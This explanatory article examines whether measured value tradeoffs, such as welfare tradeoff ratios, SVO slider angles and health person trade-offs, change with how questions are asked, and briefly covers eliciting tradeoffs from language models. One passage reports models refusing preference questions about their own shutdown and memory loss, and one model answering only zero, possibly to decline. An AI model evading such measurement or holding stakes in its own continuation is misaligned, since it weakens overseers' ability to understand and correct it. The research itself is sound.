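# Whether measured value tradeoffs depend on how the question is asked, in people and in language models

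## What a value tradeoff is and how answers become a number

A value tradeoff is the amount of one good outcome a person would give up for another, expressed as a number. Psychologists and economists have long measured these tradeoffs in people, usually with questions about money. More recently, researchers have asked similar questions of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In both cases, the number is useful only if it depends on which person or model is answering and stays the same when researchers reword the question.

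A welfare tradeoff ratio is the weight a person puts on someone else's welfare relative to their own. Someone with a ratio of 0.5 would give up at most $5 so that the other person gets $10. In *Cognitive foundations for helping and harming others*, Delton, Jaeggi and colleagues (2023) asked American college students to choose between keeping $49 and letting a friend have $75. The money was imaginary, but the students had a real friend in mind. A student who lets the friend have the $75 shows a ratio of at least 49/75, or about 0.65, while one who keeps the $49 shows a lower ratio. The students averaged 0.62 towards their closest same-sex friend. Someone with exactly that ratio would keep the $49, because 0.62 times $75 is only $46.50.

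Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, write the idea as a rule for the total value, or utility, that a person attaches to an outcome:

u = own welfare + λ × other's welfare

Here λ (lambda) is the welfare tradeoff ratio. Keeping the money is worth 49, and giving is worth 75λ. Giving therefore wins when 75λ is more than 49, and in general a person gives when

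λ > amount for self / amount for other

At λ = 0 the friend's gain has no weight, and at λ = 1 it has as much weight as one's own. A negative λ means that someone would pay to make the other person worse off. The rule assumes that money converts to welfare at a constant rate that is the same for both people. Qi and colleagues state this assumption and grant that it may not hold exactly. It matters because a well-off student may give to a hard-up friend since $75 does the friend more good, and the formula will count the difference in need as higher regard for the friend.

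A single decision gives only a bound on λ. To estimate λ more closely, researchers such as Delton and colleagues offer a series of choices in which the amount for the self gradually rises or falls, and look for the switch point, where the respondent changes from one option to the other.

### Three ways to ask

The $49 decision is a choice-based question, whether it is asked alone or in a series. The respondent picks among fixed options without stating a ratio, and the researcher infers the ratio from those picks.

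In an exchange-rate question, the respondent fills in a missing amount. One version asks, "Your friend could get $75. What amount for you would be exactly as good?" Somebody with a ratio of 0.5 should answer $37.50. The missing amount can also be the friend's, as in "You could keep $49. How much would your friend have to get for that to be exactly as good?" The same person should answer $98. Dividing the first answer by 75, or 49 by the second, gives 0.5. Psychologists call this matching. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, illustrate it with gambles, asking what chance of winning $750 is as attractive as a one-in-ten chance of winning $2,500. Economists tend to call it valuation. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, define valuation as stating a value that makes two options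 equally good, and they include price lists in it. A price list is a column of choices in which one amount changes from row to row, so the respondent only chooses between options but sees the whole range of amounts while choosing.

A direct weight question leaves out the amounts, as in "If your own welfare counts as 1, how much does your friend's count?" An answer of 0.5 is already the ratio. But the respondent has no concrete sacrifice to consider and must put a number on something people rarely quantify.

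Researchers can also compute a rate of substitution from many choices without the respondent ever stating one. Such derived exchange rates are common in work on language models. The number depends on more than the question type, because two exchange-rate questions can differ in wording or in how the researcher scores a refusal. An instrument is one complete way of eliciting a preference, including its question type, wording and scoring rule.

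### Slope and ratio

Exchange-rate answers can be plotted on a graph, with the amount the other person receives on the horizontal axis and the most the respondent would give up for it on the vertical axis. If someone would give up at most $5 for a friend to get $10, $25 for $50, and $50 for $100, the three points lie on a straight line. The slope is how much more the respondent would give up for each extra dollar the friend gets. Between the first two points, the friend's gain grows by $40 and the sacrifice by $20, so the slope is 0.5. It is also 0.5 between the second and third. Dividing the sacrifice by the gain at any single point gives the same number because the line passes through zero, meaning this person would give up nothing if the friend gained nothing.

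Some experiments have found lines that miss zero. Benhabib, Bisin and Schotter (2010), in *Present-bias, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and fixed costs*, studied tradeoffs between money now and money later. A fixed cost, averaging about $4, fitted their subjects' extra preference for money now much better than the usual formula, which shrinks every delayed sum by the same proportion. A person who subtracts $4 from any delayed payment, and is otherwise perfectly patient, would value $10 later at $6 now and $100 later at $96 now. The slope is 1, while the ratios are 0.6 and 0.96.

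Suppose a second person gives to a friend in the same way, with a slope of 0.5 and a fixed reluctance, worth $4, to give anything at all. The table compares the two people.

| Friend receives | Most given up, line through zero | Ratio | Most given up, line $4 lower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5 | 0.50 | $1 | 0.10 |
| $50 | $25 | 0.50 | $21 | 0.42 |
| $100 | $50 | 0.50 | $46 | 0.46 |

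If the most a person gives up for a friend's gain of x is a + bx, the slope is b and the ratio of the amount given up to the gain is b + a/x. As x grows, a/x approaches zero, so the ratios in the last column rise towards 0.5. A study that reports slopes would put the second person at 0.5, and a study that asks only about $10 would put the same person at 0.1, though neither result would be an error.

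Choice-based questions have the same problem. The second person would keep $2 rather than let the friend have $10, which by the inequality puts λ below 0.2. The same person would give up $45 for the friend to have $100, which puts λ above 0.45. No single λ fits both decisions, even though the person is following a regular rule.

An anchor, meaning a number or position shown in the question that pulls answers towards it, can also stop the line from passing through zero. If every answer moves a fifth of the way towards a displayed $50, the first person in the table will say $14 for a gain of $10 and $50 for a gain of $100. The slope drops to 0.4, and the ratios are 1.4 and 0.5.

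### The assumption under test

Most uses of these numbers rest on the assumption that the respondent holds one value of λ for the friend and applies it to whatever sums and wording the question contains. If that is right, the ratio should be the same in all three question types, should not shift with anchors, and should stay the same when every amount is multiplied by ten. Researchers call a change in the ratio under such scaling a magnitude effect.

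Procedure invariance is the assumption that different types of question reveal the same preferences. Tversky and colleagues explain it by analogy with weighing. A pan balance shows which of two objects is heavier, and any other sound method of weighing should put them in the same order, because each object has a definite mass before anyone weighs it. The classical theory of preference assumes that people likewise have definite preferences before anyone asks about them.

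Early experiments on other kinds of tradeoff suggested that the answer depends on how the question is asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a 1988 study by Tversky and colleagues in which two options differed on pollution and on a second criterion. Of 104 people who chose between them directly, 48% took the option that was better on pollution. Another 170 people answered a matching question instead, and only 12% gave an answer that implied a preference for that option. The researchers had predicted this direction because they thought people give the more prominent criterion more weight when choosing than when matching. Studies of gambles since 1971 have found a similar pattern, in which people often choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one.

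O'Donoghue and colleagues describe two interpretations of such results. One is that people have no stored preference and construct one on the spot from whatever the question draws their attention to. The other is that people have stable preferences, but at least one of the question types measures them badly.

Their own paper adds the complication that answers are noisy, and one question type may be noisier than another. A person with a stable preference should favour the same option more than half the time in both, but may do so 55% of the time in one and 95% in the other. In principle, the 48 and 12 per cent could come from a single shared preference, if everybody mildly preferred the other option but answered almost at random when choosing and more carefully when matching. This would require a lot of noise, but the percentages alone cannot exclude it.

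O'Donoghue and colleagues re-examined experiments on gambles, 323 from the earlier literature and 424 from two recent papers. In roughly 70 to 80% of them, people looked more cautious when choosing than when valuing. But even under the strictest assumptions about noise that the researchers tried on these group percentages, only 20% of the older experiments and 12% of the newer ones departed from what stable preferences allow by more than chance. The researchers then used data linking each subject's choices to the same subject's valuations, and assumed that preferences and noise follow normal distributions. This time they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groupings, with choices more cautious in about half the groupings and valuations more cautious in the rest. Comparing percentages from two separate groups is therefore a weak test, and a good test puts both types of question to the same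 people. Even then, stability may be rejected only because the assumptions about noise are wrong.

It would be evidence against a single stored value if the same respondent, asked about the same friend and the same sums in two formats, gave ratios that differed more between the formats than repeated answers do within either one. It would also be evidence against it if the ratio followed an anchor that has no bearing on the decision. Neither the format nor the anchor changes what the friend stands to gain, so a respondent has no obvious reason to let them affect the answer.

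Stakes are different, because they are part of the decision. Delton and colleagues call their own inequality a simplification that will sometimes give the wrong answer. A person might give up $1 so that an acquaintance gets $1, but refuse to give up $1,000 so that the acquaintance gets $1,000. If a friend's life is at risk, almost no personal gain may outweigh it. In *How the mind makes welfare tradeoffs* (2016), Andrew Delton and Theresa Robertson go further and treat the size of the stakes as one of the inputs, along with others such as kinship, from which the mind computes the ratio. On that view, λ belongs to a particular person at a particular moment, and the theory predicts that it will change with the stakes. Delton and colleagues applied this reasoning to their own data from Tsimane villagers in Bolivia, who chose between 1 kg of rice for themselves and 1 kg for a neighbour, then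 between 2 kg and 2 kg. Some villagers did not always decide the same way, and the researchers did not count this as clear inconsistency. A magnitude effect is therefore evidence against a single fixed ratio, but much weaker evidence that the respondent is confused.

### When the respondent is a language model

A language model has no money of its own, so researchers often ask it to weigh two described outcomes against each other instead of its own money against a friend's. They can calculate ratios and slopes the same way they do for people, but a model's answers come about differently.

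The researcher sends the model a text, called the prompt. The model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, the software draws one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls it. At temperature 1.0 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so a model that gives option A a probability of 60% will pick it in about six runs out of ten. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely continuation, but the answer often still varies between runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to the way servers process requests. A server handles many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different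 total, which can change the word chosen when two continuations are nearly tied.

A model's answers to the same question can vary between runs. This is a nuisance, but it lets a researcher estimate how strongly the model leans one way by asking the question in a hundred fresh conversations, with no memory carried between them. This is harder with people, because a person asked a hundred times would remember their earlier answers.

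Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, which sets its base weights, the numbers that determine its output. Post-training then adjusts the model to follow instructions, adopt a certain manner and decline certain requests. Two models can start from the same base weights and go through different post-training. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) included such a pair, Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and a Hermes model that Nous Research built on it, to see which stage a measured preference comes from.

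Much refusal also comes from post-training, and a model that refuses leaves the researcher without a number. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown and loss of memory, through five instruments, five times each at temperature 1.0. The exchange-rate instrument produced usable answers 71.9% of the time, and models refused it outright in 8.6% of cases. An instrument in which the model collects points while a penalty described in words grows more severe produced usable answers 92.3% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18.4% of all the scored questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused none. Claude's usable replies to the exchange-rate questions were all exactly zero, which parses as a number but could just as easily be a way of declining to trade. If a model answers 90% of one question type and 70% of another, part of any gap between the tradeoff ratios from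 the two types may come from which questions it answered.

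## Ratios inferred from people's choices

Most of the evidence that a person has a definite ratio for each friend or acquaintance comes from choice-based questions. Delton and colleagues used a task that gives people many chances to contradict themselves. They reasoned that people could hardly make dozens of choices consistently unless a fairly exact mental quantity guided them.

### The welfare tradeoff task

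Each student made 60 decisions about their closest same-sex friend and the same 60 about an acquaintance. Each set of 60 consisted of six series of ten. Within a series, the other person's amount stayed fixed at $19, $23, $37, $46, $68 or $75, while the student's own amount changed. In the $75 series, the student's amount fell in steps of $15 from $109 to a loss of $26. The last two amounts, losses of $11 and $26, were included to detect negative ratios.

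Suppose a student keeps $109 but gives up $94 and every smaller amount. Keeping the $109 puts the ratio below 109/75, or 1.45, and giving up the $94 puts it above 94/75, or 1.25. The researchers take the midpoint, 1.35. They chose amounts for the other five series that give nearly the same ratio in each row. For example, the $19 series begins with $28 and $24, and a student who switches between those two is also assigned 1.35. Each row lowers the ratio by about 0.2, so each series has only eleven possible results, from 1.55 down to −0.45.

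Students who never switch get one of the two extreme values. Someone who gives up even the $109 might have a ratio of 1.5 or of 15, and there is no way to tell which from the choices. The researchers continue the steps and record 1.55, or −0.45 for a student who keeps the money every time. If a student switches back and forth, the researchers use the switch point that agrees with the most choices, averaging any that tie. The student's ratio for the friend is the mean over the six series.

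Delton and colleagues scored consistency in two ways. Under the stricter score, a series is perfectly consistent if it has at most one switch. Only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns of ten choices qualify, so coin tosses would produce one 1.1% of the time. The more lenient score is the percentage of choices that agree with the best-fitting switch point. Coin tosses would average 71% on this score because the researchers pick the switch point after seeing the answers.

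| Sample | People | Choices per series | Perfectly consistent series | Mean ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US students | 167 | 10 | 83–88% | 0.62 friend, 0.34 acquaintance |
| Argentine students | 131 | 10 | about 69% | 0.75 friend, 0.50 acquaintance |
| Shuar, Ecuador | 73 | 15 | 25–41% | about 0.45 for friend, acquaintance and sibling |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 23 | about 5–10, chosen during the interview | could not be scored | 1.52 close community member, 1.28 distant one |

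On the more lenient score, the US students averaged about 97% and the Argentine students 94%. Some students may have ticked the same box throughout a series to finish quickly, which would count as perfect consistency. When the researchers removed every series without a switch, 62% to 89% of the remaining series were still perfectly consistent.

When the amounts are listed in order, students can easily be consistent by watching them fall and picking a row. About half the students therefore received all 60 decisions in scrambled order. They were nearly as consistent as the others, and the only significant drop was in perfect consistency towards friends in Argentina. This is good evidence that the ordered list did not create the consistency. It doesn't show whether the two presentations give the same ratio, since two groups can be equally consistent around different values.

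Students also have years of practice with money and arithmetic that most of the Shuar, who farm and forage in the Ecuadorian Amazon, did not have. The Shuar chose between $10 for the other person and amounts for themselves that ranged from $14.50 down to a loss of $3.50, in scrambled order. If they had tossed a coin for each of the 15 choices, all their answers would fit a single switch point only 0.05% of the time. On a gentler measure, the share of choices that agree with the best switch point, coin tosses would score 68%. The Shuar scored 85 to 88%, so about two choices in fifteen disagreed with that point. This is far from random but also some way from the "precise" variable that the theory describes. Delton and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not specify how precise the variable must be.

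For the Tsimane, the researchers replaced money with rice. An interviewer held up cards with pictures of rice bags and adjusted the amounts after each answer to find the switch point. The resulting averages look very generous, in large part because of the scoring. The mean ratio for an unknown Tsimane from another community was 1.59, as if people would give up 3 kg so that a stranger could have 2 kg. A Tsimane participant who gave at every ratio offered received a score of 10, whereas a student who always gave received 1.55. Two of the 18 people who answered about the unknown Tsimane scored 10, and recording those two as 1.55 would lower the mean to about 0.65. The table therefore cannot show that the Tsimane are more generous than Californian students. Delton and colleagues also treat these results as tentative because the sample was so small.

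### Agreement across stakes

Only the student's own amount changes within a series, so a perfect score shows that the student has a cut-off for their own money, but not that the cut-off comes from a ratio. A student who keeps any amount from $20 up and gives away anything less would be perfectly consistent in all six series. If λ is constant, though, the cut-off should be about four times as high when the friend stands to get $75 as when the friend stands to get $19.

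Only a comparison between series can test this. Delton and colleagues report that the ratios from the six series went together closely, with a Cronbach's α between 0.89 and 0.95. For k series, the coefficient is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the k series / variance of each person's total)

The value of α is close to 1 when people who score high in one series also score high in the others. But adding 0.3 to everyone's ratio in one series would not change α, because it would not change any variance in the formula. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, warn about this in research where several people rate the same faces. A high α there means that the raters put the faces in a similar order, but one rater may still give every face a much higher rating than another does.

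The same gap matters here. Take three imaginary students who pay no attention to what the friend would get and keep any amount above a private cut-off. Scoring them by the rules of the task on three of the actual series gives these ratios:

| Student keeps any amount from | $19 series | $37 series | $75 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| $20 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| $40 | 1.55 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
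| Average | 1.02 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

All three students are perfectly consistent in every series, and α across the three columns is 0.94, near the top of the range that Delton and colleagues found. But the average ratio falls by about two-thirds between the $19 series and the $75 series, and none of the students used a ratio to choose.

Nothing suggests that the real students behaved like this, but the example weakens one argument in the paper. Delton and colleagues find it hard to see how people who followed rough rules of thumb could have been so consistent, but a dollar cut-off is a rough rule of thumb and produces perfect scores. They also point out that simple rules should make ratios cluster at a few round values such as 0, 0.5 and 1, whereas their participants' ratios were spread over the whole range. That is a fair objection to rules like "give if the friend gets at least twice as much",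 but it is weaker against private dollar cut-offs, which can differ from one student to the next.

Comparing the average ratio in each of the six series would show whether it changes with the stakes between $19 and $75, but Delton and colleagues report averages pooled over all six. A coefficient of absolute agreement, like the one Kramer and colleagues calculate alongside α, would also help, because it falls when ratios are generally higher in one series than in another.

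Adding more series raises α even if the agreement between any two stays the same. If the six series vary about equally, an α of 0.89 requires an average correlation between pairs of only 0.57, and an α of 0.95 requires 0.76. These correlations are still substantial. A student who is more generous than most when the friend would get $19 is usually more generous than most when the friend would get $75, so something about the student or the friendship must carry over from one series to the next. However, α does not measure whether the average ratio is the same at each stake.

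### Reading a ratio from a slider

*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the Social Value Orientation (SVO) Slider, which is shorter than the sixty-decision task. Social value orientation is an older name for the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes, and researchers usually measure it towards an unidentified stranger. Qi and colleagues regard it as fundamentally the same quantity as λ.

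The SVO Slider has six items. Each is a line with a pair of payoffs at either end, and the respondent marks the preferred point between them. One line runs from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other person to 50 for oneself and 100 for the other. Another runs from 85 and 15 to 50 and 100. The researcher averages the six chosen amounts for each person and turns them into an angle:

angle = arctan((average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50))

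Someone who always takes as much as possible for themselves scores between about −8° and 8°. The exact angle depends on their choice in one item, where their own payoff is 85 whichever option they choose. Someone who always gives the other person as much as possible scores 61°. Murphy and colleagues label angles from about −12° to 22° individualistic and those from 22° to 57° prosocial.

A person who follows the simple rule for λ should choose only the ends of the lines, even though the lines look continuous. On the line from 100 and 50 to 50 and 100, the person loses one unit for each unit the other person gains, so the whole trade is worth making if λ is above 1 and none of it is if λ is below 1. Qi and colleagues show that every item therefore works like a choice between two options. The six thresholds are at −0.43, 0, 0.41, 0.43, 1 and 2.33. Two people with ratios of 0.5 and 0.9 should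 give identical answers because no threshold lies between them, even though one values the other person's welfare almost twice as much as the other does.

Meaningless answers can also produce an angle that looks meaningful. Someone who marks the midpoint of all six lines without reading them gets 22.6°, just inside the prosocial band. Bakker and Dijkstra (2021) found in *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* that the instrument sorts random answers unevenly among its categories.

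Qi and colleagues designed the Lambda Slider to get a ratio from a single response. As the respondent moves the marker to the right, the other person's payoff rises at a steady rate. The respondent's own payoff is highest with the marker at zero and falls faster and faster as the marker moves away from zero in either direction. If x is the position of the marker, the payoffs are

own payoff = −ax² + b

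other's payoff = 2ax + c

where a sets the scale and b and c shift the two amounts up or down. Putting them into the rule for utility gives

u = −ax² + b + λ(2ax + c)

The rate at which u changes with x is −2ax + 2aλ, which is positive when x is below λ, zero when x equals λ and negative when x is above λ. So u has a single peak at x = λ, whatever the values of the constants b and c. A person who wants the best available outcome will therefore stop the marker at λ, the number the researcher is trying to measure.

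One can also think of x as the price of giving the other person one more unit. A small move to the right costs the respondent 2ax for every 2a the other person gains, or x per unit. At x = 0.3, the respondent pays 30 cents for each extra dollar the other person receives. Someone with a ratio of 0.5 will pay that and keep moving right until the price reaches 50 cents.

In their first experiment Qi and colleagues set a to 11.25, b to 70 and c to 50, and let x run from −2 to 2. For a person with a λ of 0.5, some of the positions compare as follows:

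| Marker position | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Total value at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 50.0 | 95.0 |
| 0.5 | 67.2 | 61.3 | 97.8 |
| 1 | 58.8 | 72.5 | 95.0 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 95.0 | 72.5 |

Because the peak is shallow, a respondent who stops 0.1 away from the best position loses only about a ninth of a unit and has little reason to place the marker exactly. A single response should therefore be somewhat noisy, even from someone whose ratio never changes.

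### How closely the formats agree

A measure can't be expected to correlate with another measure much more strongly than it correlates with itself when repeated. Murphy and colleagues gave the SVO Slider twice, a week apart, to 46 people who had a chance of receiving the payoffs they chose. The angles from the two sessions correlated at 0.915. Later studies mostly found lower correlations, and one that also had real money at stake found only 0.35.

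De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, measured 495 members of a Dutch survey panel once a month for six months. Correlations between months ranged from 0.66 (between the first and last) to 0.84, and the average angle stayed between 27° and 29°. The researchers excluded about 14% of the response sets as inconsistent, which makes the results look somewhat more stable than they otherwise would. Even so, both the rank order and the average level stayed stable for half a year when the questions were the same.

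In Experiment 1, Qi and colleagues compared the two sliders directly. They analysed 30 people, each of whom had listed ten others they knew, from family members to adversaries. Participants made hypothetical allocations towards all ten on the Lambda Slider and towards four of them on the SVO Slider, each time twice in the same session. The two Lambda measurements correlated at 0.859 and the two SVO measurements at 0.952. The comparison favours the SVO Slider, because each of its scores combines six responses. Averaging n responses reduces the noise according to

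r′/(1 − r′) = n × r/(1 − r)

where r is the reliability of one response and r′ that of the average. Three Lambda responses should reach about 0.948, which nearly matches the SVO Slider with half as many answers.

The correlation between the two instruments was 0.866, close to the limit of about 0.90 set by the noise in each (the square root of 0.859 × 0.952). But the choice of recipients made a high correlation easier to get, because the average λ ranged from 0.86 for the person closest to the participant to −0.86 for the most distant. Any two formats that detect a preference for relatives over enemies will correlate strongly across such a list, even if they disagree about which of two friends matters more.

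Murphy and colleagues' study had no such advantage, because its participants divided money with a randomly chosen person. It compared the SVO Slider with the Ring Measure, which consists of 24 choices, and found an average correlation of 0.649. That is lower, but the Ring Measure correlated at only 0.599 with itself on retest, which would limit the figure to about 0.74. The SVO Slider put people in the same category as the Ring Measure 75% of the time, and in the same category as the Triple-Dominance Measure, which has nine questions with three options each, 74% of the time. Since about 59% of people were classified as prosocial and 35% as individualistic, unrelated instruments would have agreed about 47% of the time.

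These figures again concern ranking. Experiment 3 by Qi and colleagues shows how much λ can change while the ranking stays the same. They analysed 76 people who used three versions of the Lambda Slider for the same six recipients. The versions differed only in the constants b and c. The respondent always ended up with more than the recipient on one version and always with less on another, while either could happen on the third, balanced version. All three should give the same λ because the constants drop out of the derivation.

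People largely kept their rank order across versions, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.80. But the average λ was 1.04 on the version where the respondent had more, 0.22 on the balanced one and 0.08 where the recipient had more. An average of 1.04 would mean that participants valued other people's welfare about as much as their own, while 0.08 would mean they hardly valued it. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to a dislike of unequal outcomes, which the simple rule leaves out. It is reasonable to care about who ends up better off, so the participants need not have been confused. Still, each ratio describes these participants only for a particular set of payoffs.

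One of the six recipients in the experiment was a named victim of the 2023 wildfires on Maui, Hawaii. After the slider questions, participants also divided $2 of real money between themselves and a recovery fund for the island, and the researchers paid out both shares. The measured λ for the victim correlated with the donation at 0.448 on the balanced version, 0.453 where the respondent had more and 0.349 where the recipient had more. A correlation of 0.45 means that the slider accounts for about a fifth of the variation in donations, which is useful even though it was a single hypothetical answer about one victim and the money went to a general fund. The correlation is also stronger than the 0.239 that Murphy and colleagues found between SVO angles and cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best choice may also depend on what a player expects the other to do.

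The donations are weaker evidence of whether any of the measured ratios is the right size. The average λ for the victim was 1.93 when the respondent had more and 1.15 on the balanced version, but both measures predicted donations equally well. Taken literally, the simple rule also implies that anyone with a ratio above 1 should donate the whole $2 and anyone below 1 should keep it. In fact, 58% of participants did one or the other, and the rest divided the money.

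Choice-based formats thus rank people's generosity similarly, but their estimates of average generosity match much less well. The similar rankings also come from a narrow range of questions. In the series of ten, the Ring Measure and both sliders, respondents choose among ready-made combinations of payoffs for themselves and another person, and never have to come up with a number. The two sliders in Experiment 1 also had the same screen layout. A habit of reading such displays in a certain way, such as looking for the point where both people get the same payoff, would make the results agree whether or not a stored λ lay behind the answers.

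## Direct questions and exchange-rate questions put to people

People have to come up with a number to answer either a direct weight question or an exchange-rate question. No published study appears to have asked the same people both questions about the same friend, which would be the obvious way to compare them. The comparison therefore has to rely on studies of related tradeoffs, mainly between illnesses and between money now and money later.

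In the health studies, respondents weigh one group of patients against another and give up nothing themselves. *I Choose For You* (2026) argues that people who decide for someone else in this way have a reason to answer carefully only to the extent that they care about that person. The paper proposes having people trade their own money for the other person's outcome at various exchange rates, much as researchers do when they measure λ. The health studies can show that changing the question's format changes the answers, but the change might be larger or smaller if respondents had to give up their own money.

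### What each question makes people do

Most people find it easy to choose between two options, but they may decide mainly on whichever feature seems most important. *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) describes an experiment with two highway safety programmes, one that saved 100 lives for $55 million and one that saved 30 lives for $12 million. People usually chose the first. A similar group instead filled in how many lives the expensive programme would have to save to be as attractive as the cheaper one. They usually wrote more than 100, which implies that the expensive programme was the worse option at 100 lives. The pollution experiment by Tversky and colleagues found the same kind of reversal.

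Exchange-rate questions make people attend to both amounts, but adjusting a number until two options match is an unfamiliar task, and some people get it wrong. In one experiment on health, 5 of the 31 people who filled in a written form consistently gave a number below the one they had to match when the question called for a number above it. Because respondents found the matching number of patients hard to state, *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* (2025) led them towards it through a series of choices instead of asking for it directly. When the missing amount is a price, people can think of what similar things cost. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* proposes that they do this, and that their answers therefore depend less on the other options on display than choices do. A friend's welfare has no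 market price, so someone who has to put an amount on it has less to base that amount on.

People can answer a direct weight question quickly, but a judgement of importance means little unless the amounts are specified. Someone who says that health matters ten times as much as money has not said whether they would pay $1,000 to avoid a cold. Decision analysts, who help organisations make choices with several goals, therefore recommend stating both ends of each range, for example by comparing a change from full health to blindness with a change from full health to death.

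Even when the question contains the amounts, people may take little notice of them. Baron and Ubel had 70 people rate the good done by 16 treatments, such as removing warts from hands, on a scale from no good at all to as much good as preventing a death at no cost. Each treatment appeared at a low, a middle and a high price, and the instructions said to take the price into account. The high price was four times the low one, but the average rating fell only from 46.4 to 43.2. The question did not ask for the good done per dollar, so no particular drop would have been correct. But at the high price an insurer could treat only a quarter as many patients for the same money, and the screen showed how many cases $1 million would cover.

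The researchers then showed each person a priority list built from that person's own ratings. Forty-seven of the 70 people wanted to move at least one treatment. They had a slight tendency to move expensive and beneficial treatments up, with average correlations of about 0.1.

### Weighing illnesses against each other

Health economists need to know how bad one condition is relative to another in order to decide which treatments to fund. Their exchange-rate question is the person trade-off, which asks how many people cured of one condition would do as much good as a given number cured of another. Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001), in *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*, put it to 20 people, mostly students, along with two direct weight questions about the same conditions:

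- **Scale:** Where does blindness belong on a line from 0 (no impairment) to 100 (blind and deaf)?
- **Times as bad:** How many times as bad as blindness is being both blind and deaf?
- **Person trade-off:** How many people would have to be cured of blindness to do as much good as curing 10 people who are blind and deaf?

Each answer implies how bad blindness is as a fraction of being blind and deaf. Somebody who answers 26 to the person trade-off puts it at 10/26, or 0.38. The averages were:

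| Condition | Scale | Person trade-off | Times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Deaf | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Blind in one eye | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Deaf in one ear | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

An insurer using these numbers would treat ten cures of combined blindness and deafness as worth 13 cures of blindness by the scale, 26 by the person trade-off and 59 by the "times as bad" question. The two direct weight questions, the scale and "times as bad", gave the results furthest apart, with the exchange-rate question in between. Yet the two direct questions are logically equivalent, because if blindness is half as bad as the combined condition, the combined condition is twice as bad as blindness. So knowing that a study asked for weights directly is not enough to predict whether its numbers will be high or low.

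Baron and colleagues suggest that people give numbers that are too high in both kinds of question. A high number makes blindness look worse on the scale, but milder in the "times as bad" question, where the number describes how much worse the combined condition is. A second experiment, with 48 people, tested this by reversing the person trade-off. Respondents said how many people who were both blind and deaf would have to be cured to match 100 cures of blindness, so their answers fell between 0 and 100, as on the scale. Across the conditions that all three measures shared, the average badness was 0.47 on the scale, 0.40 with the reversed trade-off and 0.35 with the original one. Reversing the question closed 0.05 of the 0.12 gap, leaving the other 0.07 to be explained by something else about the scale.

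If the same habit applies to money between friends, the two exchange-rate questions would also give different values of λ. When people name the amount for themselves that is as good as $75 for the friend, they would tend to name too much, which makes λ too high. When they name the amount for the friend that is as good as $49 for themselves, they would also tend to name too much, but this makes λ too low.

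There is good reason to think that the scale in particular exaggerates. Of the 20 people in the first experiment, 19 said that it is worse for a blind person to become deaf as well than for a healthy person to go blind, which implies that blindness is less than half as bad as being both blind and deaf. But when they filled in the scale straight afterwards, 19 of the 20 put blindness at 50 or higher, and 16 of them put it at 60 or higher. The instructions had asked them to make the distances on the scale match how large they judged the differences between conditions to be.

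The exaggeration matters most for minor conditions. For *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices* (1996), Peter Ubel and colleagues asked economics students to rate a small cyst on the hand that causes mild pain about once a month, which an aspirin relieves. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 100 is perfect health, the average answer was 92. Taken literally, this means curing 13 such cysts does more good than saving a life. A scale in whole points is also too coarse for such comparisons, since even a rating of 99 would make curing 100 cysts equal to saving one life.

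In a second survey, the researchers gave each student rationing choices between groups of patients, with numbers calculated from that student's earlier answers. If those answers were right, the student should have found the two groups equally deserving. But the students' choices put the value of treating severely ill people at between ten and 100,000 times what their earlier answers implied. The same happened with two other standard methods, in which people give up years of life or accept a risk of death for better health, so the scale was not the only cause. The rationing choices were not a reliable standard either, because one treatment could come out as ten times more beneficial than another in one scenario and a hundred times more beneficial in a different one.

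Rating scales and person trade-offs use different kinds of numbers, and they also describe different situations. A rating scale usually has people imagine their own health, while a person trade-off is about curing others and may involve deciding who gets treated. *Value measurement in cost-utility analysis* (1998) removed these differences in situation one at a time. Researchers randomly gave 222 prospective jurors one of five surveys. Three used rating scales, about having a condition oneself, about somebody else having it, or about the benefit of curing somebody else. The other two used person trade-offs, either to compare benefits or to decide whom to treat within a budget. Conditions looked milder in both trade-off surveys than in all three rating surveys, and the results did not differ within either type, though with about 45 people per survey, the study could have missed small differences.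 The result suggests that the gap comes mainly from the question format rather than from whose health people had in mind.

### When the answers agree

The gap shrinks when people answer both kinds of question together. In their first experiment, Baron and colleagues repeated the person trade-off questions, placing each one right after the matching "times as bad" question. The average for blindness fell from 0.38 to 0.26, closer to the 0.17 from the direct question. Nine of the 20 people now gave identical answers to both, although their original trade-off answers had been different. Only four seemed to resist treating the trade-off as a question about how bad the conditions are.

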